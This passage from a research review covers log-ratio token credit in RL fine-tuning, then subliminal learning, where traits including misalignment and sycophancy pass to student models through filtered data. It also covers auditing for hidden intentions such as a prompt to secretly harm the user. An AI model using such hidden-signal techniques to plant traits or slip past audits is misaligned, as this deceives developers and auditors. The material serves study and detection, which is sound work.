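| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 47.6% | 53.1% | 52.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, puzzles | 60.1% | 63.1% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
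| Qwen3-8B, puzzles | 59.6% | 66.0% | 68.7% | 69.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B, puzzles | 56.2% | 61.2% | 61.6% | 66.1% |

RLCSD had the highest average in every row. It beat GRPO by 3 to 7 points on the puzzles but by at most 1.4 points in maths, where its leads of 0.5 and 0.1 points for the last two models are too small to mean much. RLCSD's success rate was less than a point above GRPO's on two tests where the model acts as an agent, carrying out household tasks and shopping online.

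The best evidence for the subtraction is an ablation on Qwen3-4B. Without the subtraction, using only the correct solution, RLCSD scored 74.8% in maths and 61.5% on the puzzles, below GRPO on both. Using the contrast as the advantage, without the verifier's control over direction, gave 75.7% and 62.4%, also below GRPO. RLCSD therefore needed both the subtraction and the verifier's control to beat GRPO on this model.

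Baumann and colleagues were more successful without an outcome reward. They trained the student towards a teacher with a correct solution and away from one with a wrong solution, weighting the two equally. Accuracy improved steadily and responses grew only gradually. The method also worked in a model without a thinking mode and in one where thinking was already on. It still needed a verifier to identify which solutions were correct.

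### When a log-ratio measures value

*Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what would make the log-ratio a valid form of credit. The relevant quantity is a token's action value. If the only reward is for a correct answer, this is the probability that the model will answer correctly after writing that token and continuing as usual.

A log-ratio is directly related to this value in one special case. Let q₁(v) be the probability of token v among responses that will go on to succeed, and q₀(v) its probability among those that will fail. Bayes' rule then gives

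log [q₁(v) / q₀(v)] = log-odds of success after v − log-odds of success before v.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success and is equally likely to write A or B next. Its chance rises to 80% after A and falls to 20% after B. A will appear in 80% of the successful responses and 20% of the failed ones, so its log-ratio is log 4 = 1.39. This equals the change in the log-odds of success, which rise from 0 at 50% to 1.39 at 80%. In this case, the log-ratio always ranks tokens by their value.

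This result requires the two prompted distributions to be the model's own distributions given success and given failure. Showing the model a correct solution doesn't guarantee that. For example, if a problem has both an algebraic and a geometric solution and the context contains the algebraic one, the first words of a correct geometric argument may get a negative score.

Scores that rank tokens correctly can still distort training if the distances between them are wrong. For example, three tokens might have values of 0, 1 and 2 but scores of 0, 1 and 4. Moving two percentage points of probability from the middle token to the other two, one point each, leaves the average value unchanged but raises the average score. Training on the score would therefore favour this change even though it does not improve success.

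### Three checks

Nguyen and colleagues propose checking whether the score tracks success, whether the context was written from the response it scores, and how the training loss uses the score. They applied these checks to gpt-oss-20b, which they trained on maths problems and tested on AIME 2025. Another language model read each response and wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. The two-sided score is the log-ratio of probabilities under the two explanations.

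For the first check, they averaged the score over each response and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two-sided score's AUC was 0.505, or 0.474 after adjusting for length. A separate language model given the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained enough information to do better.

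The one-sided score, which compares the helpful explanation with no explanation, averaged −0.033 on right responses and −0.050 on wrong ones. The log-ratio must average zero or less over text from the unprompted copy, as the first section showed, so only the small gap between the two averages is informative. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless count the negative average on right responses against the score.

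A low AUC is a warning of failure at the token level but not quite the proof they take it to be, because their condition allows the scale of the score to differ between positions. A few positions with large scores could then dominate a response's average, even if the score ranked the possible tokens correctly at every position.

The second check was for circularity, because an explanation written from a response may share its wording and method, which can raise the score whether or not the response is right. The researchers therefore scored responses using explanations written for other attempts at the same problem. The AUC was 0.588 with a response's own explanations and 0.512 with another attempt's. A version that stated correct facts had an AUC of 0.416 across all responses but 0.587 when comparing only responses to the same problem, so changing the source of the explanations didn't produce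 a consistently useful score.

For the third check, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model with five combinations of the outcome reward and the token score. These models scored 24.2% to 33.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 64.2% for the model trained on the outcome reward alone. The models trained with token scores gave complete, properly formatted answers more often, so unfinished answers don't explain their lower accuracy. Two of the combinations kept the model close to a fixed reference model, but that didn't improve accuracy.

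In a separate analysis, the 10% of positions where the model was least certain received 57% to 71% of the token-level credit, ignoring sign. Those may be the positions where the model chooses between approaches, so this isn't necessarily a fault. Errors in the score at those positions therefore have a large effect on training.

The results on biology questions were much better. Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues, using a sentence that gave the correct answer as the only context. With thinking off, the AUC was 0.924 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With thinking on, the AUC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AUC before training, but their recommendation rests on two set-ups that differ in model, subject, context and loss.

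### Why the two papers disagree

Both Pan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues contrasted a good context with a bad one, but they did so in different ways.

| | Pan and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues, maths |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 (1.7B to 8B) and Olmo-3-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
| Good context | Full solution with the final answer | Explanation with some numbers hidden |
| Bad context | Four failed attempts, averaged | One explanation with explicit wrong numbers |
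| Same template for both | Yes | No |
| Token score can reverse the verifier's direction | No | Yes |
| Maths accuracy compared with outcome reward alone | 0.1 to 1.4 points higher | 30 to 40 points lower |

The contexts may explain much of the difference in how well the scores track success. Nguyen and colleagues hid the numbers in the helpful explanation to prevent copying, and often added formatting advice, but the wrong explanation stated its numbers outright. Their contrast therefore included the effect of seeing explicit numbers, which Pan and colleagues designed their identical template to cancel.

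Pan and colleagues' contrast separated right responses from wrong ones. Its average was positive for 98.9% of right responses, even with a single wrong solution, and with four wrong solutions it was negative for more than 92% of wrong responses. In their experiments, as in the biology test, the context gave the final answer, so a response could score high just by agreeing with that answer, which the verifier already checks. To improve on GRPO, a token score has to distinguish between tokens within one response, and a good AUC doesn't show that it can.

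The losses also differ in whether they can penalize a token in a correct response. Suppose seven of eight responses are right. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the outcome reward, each right response has an advantage of 1 − 6/7 = 0.14. Three of their five combinations could subtract up to 0.5 from this, which would lower a token's advantage to −0.36 and train the model against that token. RLCSD would lower the advantage no further than zero.

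The failure on AIME therefore shows that subtracting a bad context isn't enough to make a useful score, not that RLCSD failed to replicate. The closest to a replication is a test by He and colleagues, who ran RLCSD as a baseline on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. It beat GRPO in eight of ten comparisons, but by an average of only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. They used the correct answer instead of a full solution as the privileged context, which may have weakened the method.

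### More credit or less?

Researchers also disagree about how to use a token's log-ratio. He et al. treat a large shift under either praise or condemnation as a sign that the token mostly reflects style. Their method reduces such tokens' credit by up to 20%, then rescales all tokens' credit to keep the total the same. Averaged over five maths competitions, it scored 53.7% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 49.0% for GRPO, and 73.3% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.2% for GRPO.

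*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* compares the normal prompt with one that also asks for a wrong answer, and gives more credit to tokens where the KL divergence between the two distributions is larger. The weight depends on rank, so a token at the 90th percentile of its response always gets a weight of 0.9. This avoids giving nearly all the credit to a few extreme tokens. The outcome reward still determines whether tokens are reinforced or discouraged. For images, the method compares the normal prompt with an empty one, and it raised Janus-Pro-7B's score for matching a description to 0.89, from 0.85 with GRPO.

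On a test of maths problems with images, the method scored 83.1%, while the same training without token weights scored 82.1%. Replacing the request for a wrong answer with the neutral prompt "Answer the question" gave 82.3%, so most of this small gain may have come from the content of the negative prompt.

Other methods use the direction of the log-ratio but differ in which direction they reward. *Rebellious Student* (2026) gives extra credit in correct responses to tokens that were less likely under the teacher than under the student, on the grounds that these are the student's own successful ideas. RLCSD gives extra credit to tokens that the correct solution makes more likely. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) uses the log-ratio only to divide credit within a reasoning step whose total credit is already fixed.

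Beating GRPO doesn't show that a method has found the tokens that matter. In He and colleagues' experiments, raising the credit of sensitive tokens by up to 20% also beat GRPO, though by less than lowering it did. Lowering their credit by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse, even though these were supposed to be the less informative tokens. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would be a useful control, because it would keep the uneven credit but remove its connection to the log-ratio.

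## Traits passed on through text that does not mention them

When a teacher's solution makes responses shorter or removes words like "Wait", a reader can see the change. A prompt can also change text in ways no reader would notice, and a student trained on that text can still pick up the trait the prompt described. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

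### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 with a system prompt telling it that it loved owls. The teacher continued lists of random numbers. The researchers filtered the lists and used them to fine-tune the student, a copy of GPT-4.1 without the prompt. A control student was trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been given a favourite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Preferences also passed through code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

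Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the prompted version of this experiment is a special case of context distillation. It is unusual only in that the training requests are unrelated to the prompt.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered examples per student. In Qwen2.5-7B, the student whose teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

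Other results were less consistent. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the control to name those animals. Gemma3-4B showed smaller effects, and Ministral-8B almost none. After training, the share of Qwen's replies about animals that were clean answers also fell from 99% to about half.

A simple classifier trained to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control's had an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

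### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its number output is a + b, and its liking for owls is b. Fine-tuning the teacher to like owls raises b to 1, which also raises the teacher's number output from 0 to 1.

The student then trains only to match the number output. That output depends equally on both weights, so training raises each to 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's numbers exactly and has half the teacher's liking for owls. If the liking for owls were a − b instead, the same training would leave it at zero.

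More generally, let Δ be the small change in weights that produced the teacher, and let J be the matrix of how much each training output changes per unit of each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss, a gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is

η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. A small step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the training requests are about.

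This argument covers a teacher whose weights have changed, but a prompted teacher has the same weights as the student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed shift in the model's activations. Almost none of the preference transferred to the student when they removed this shift from the prompted teacher while it wrote numbers, but the preference did transfer when they applied the shift without the prompt.

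Training on the numbers gave the student a similar shift, which then affected its answers about animals. Undoing the shift removed more than half, but not all, of the learned preference. The shift also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, including frogs and giraffes, neither steering nor training on the teacher's numbers ever made the model name the animal.

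The learned preference can depend on the system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. As with inoculation prompting, a test under one prompt can miss a trait that appears under another.

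Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small adapter. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, so the effect doesn't require an adapter.

### Teachers and students from different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls didn't transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested the role of the shared starting point more closely, using small models that differed in initial weights, training data or both. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

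When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the two models had different initial weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A shared starting model therefore makes a large difference when the student learns from numbers, though it isn't necessary.

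Whether the teacher and student were the same model mattered much less in on-policy distillation, where the teacher's preference for an animal transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Tang and colleagues had screened the students' text for the animal's name and related words, but the loss still included the teacher's probabilities for those words. In a version of the loss that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, excluding animal names sharply reduced transfer, though some remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

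These teachers learned their preference from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Still, the result shows that inspecting the text is even less informative in on-policy training, because the teacher wrote none of it.

### What a filter leaves behind

In context distillation, developers can filter out a response that mentions owls or breaks a policy, but not a slight preference for some numbers over others that is spread across thousands of acceptable responses.

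Hu and colleagues show that one can, in principle, recover the whole prompt from such data by searching for the prompt under which the same model best predicts the teacher's responses. As in context distillation, the average loss is a constant plus a KL divergence, here from the model's distribution under the real prompt to its distribution under the candidate. The real prompt therefore gives the smallest loss, and under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but their search method, SALVE, often works with 10,000 filtered examples. It trains artificial input vectors to predict the data, asks the model to put them into words, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs across four animals, SALVE produced a prompt that named the right animal.

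SALVE also recovered the animal from data that had barely changed the Llama students trained on it. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt in both training and testing, the students picked up the preference. So a student that seems unaffected is weak evidence that the data are clean, because a different training set-up might bring out the trait.

The student's behavior can also change on requests very different from those used in training. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to general instructions, leaving out any that mentioned counting or spelling. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student scored 26.6%.

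In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number sequences did the same for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names, so a developer who tested only male names would have missed this. These teachers were fine-tuned, and a teacher that is only prompted may not be able to pass on such complex behaviour.

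The prompted model doesn't have to write the data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduces a way to select existing preference pairs by their log-ratios under a system prompt. The method scores each pair by subtracting the rejected response's log-ratio from the preferred response's. Hu and colleagues used it with a prompt describing extreme sycophancy to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. DPO on those pairs made all five of their models more sycophantic, including four that were not used to select the pairs.

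### Working back to the prompt

A log-ratio can also help to detect these traces, because a response that is more probable under a prompt is evidence for that prompt. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tests this as follows:

1. Give a chat model a hidden system prompt and collect its answers. Remove text answers that contain revealing words or that a model judge finds suspicious.
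2. Write a short description of the assistant for each candidate prompt, such as "The assistant loves owls", and a neutral one for no prompt.
3. Put each description in front of the question and compute the answer's log-probability with the base model, which is the model before its training as an assistant.
4. Subtract one log-probability from the other to get a log-ratio, and add up the log-ratios of several answers to get the score.

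The table gives the AUC for Olmo 3 7B. The last column shows the better result from two chat models, GPT-4.1 and Olmo itself, which were given both system prompts and asked to identify the one that produced the answers.

| Prompts compared | Type of answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 30 answers | Asking a chat model, 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or no prompt | Text | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
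| Loves owls or loves trains | Text | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Loves owls or no prompt | Numbers | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Loves owls or loves trains | Numbers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Secretly wants to harm the user or no prompt | Text | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The prompt about harm also told the model that it had no opportunity to act on its desire and should be helpful, harmless and honest. In most of these comparisons, one answer reveals little, but small differences add up over 30 answers.

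Answer length could explain some of this, because the score is a sum over tokens and some prompts lead to longer answers. Amram therefore used regression to remove the part of each score that length could predict. In the text comparison between the owl prompt and no prompt, the AUC for a single answer fell from 0.88 to 0.81. In the other comparisons, it changed by at most 0.01.

The regression doesn't remove other differences in style. Even after filtering, 56% of the owl-loving model's text answers used the first person, compared with 4% without a prompt. That difference is easy to see, so the high score in the first row isn't good evidence of a hidden signal.

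A bigger problem is that a comparison with no prompt can show that the model had some system prompt without showing which one. In Amram's tests, incorrect descriptions of an assistant that loves eagles or trains separated the owl-loving model's text from unprompted text about as well as the correct description did. A general description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" also separated them perfectly, although the owl prompt contained no secret.

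Comparing two similar prompts gives better evidence that the method detects their content, because fewer other differences could explain the result. Amram compared a secret desire to harm the user with a secret desire to become the user's closest friend, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. With 30 text answers, the method's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the better chat model. With number sequences, the method did no better than chance.

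### What an auditor must already suspect

The method can only choose from a list of prompts that somebody has thought of. With six candidates, it identified the right one 50% of the time from ten text answers and 56% of the time from 30, compared with 17% for guessing. If the real prompt isn't on the list, the method still picks the closest match.

Developers checking their own distillation data know the prompt and can run the model that wrote the responses, so they can compute the exact log-ratio between the prompted and unprompted copies. In distinguishing answers written with the secret-harm prompt from answers written with no prompt, this ratio gave an AUC of 0.97 from a single answer, against 0.62 for the base model. Computing it again after filtering would show whether the prompt is still detectable in the remaining data.

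A prompt can be detectable without making a student behave badly. Amram trained students on the answers written under the secret-harm prompt. These students were no more harmful than control students, but the base model could tell the two groups' answers apart with an AUC of 0.94 from 30 answers.

Outside auditors may not have access to the model that wrote the text, but a base model from another family can partly replace it. Qwen's base model detected the secret-harm prompt in Olmo's answers with an AUC of 0.82, whereas Qwen's chat model reached only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts.

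The base model's scores also overstate the evidence. In Amram's examples, two answers written under the secret-harm prompt score +0.7 and +1.1 against the secret-friend prompt. Uncorrected, the total of 1.8 means odds of about six to one for secret harm. Amram's calibration multiplies scores in this comparison by about 0.3, which reduces the odds to about 1.7 to one. The right correction varies between prompts and models, so an auditor has to estimate it by giving the audited model each candidate prompt and scoring the answers.

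An auditor with no candidates could use SALVE to suggest some, but SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from activation steering instead of a prompt. Amram's tests cover only intentions that came from a system prompt. If training had put an objective into the model's weights, the auditor might not find a short description that matched it.
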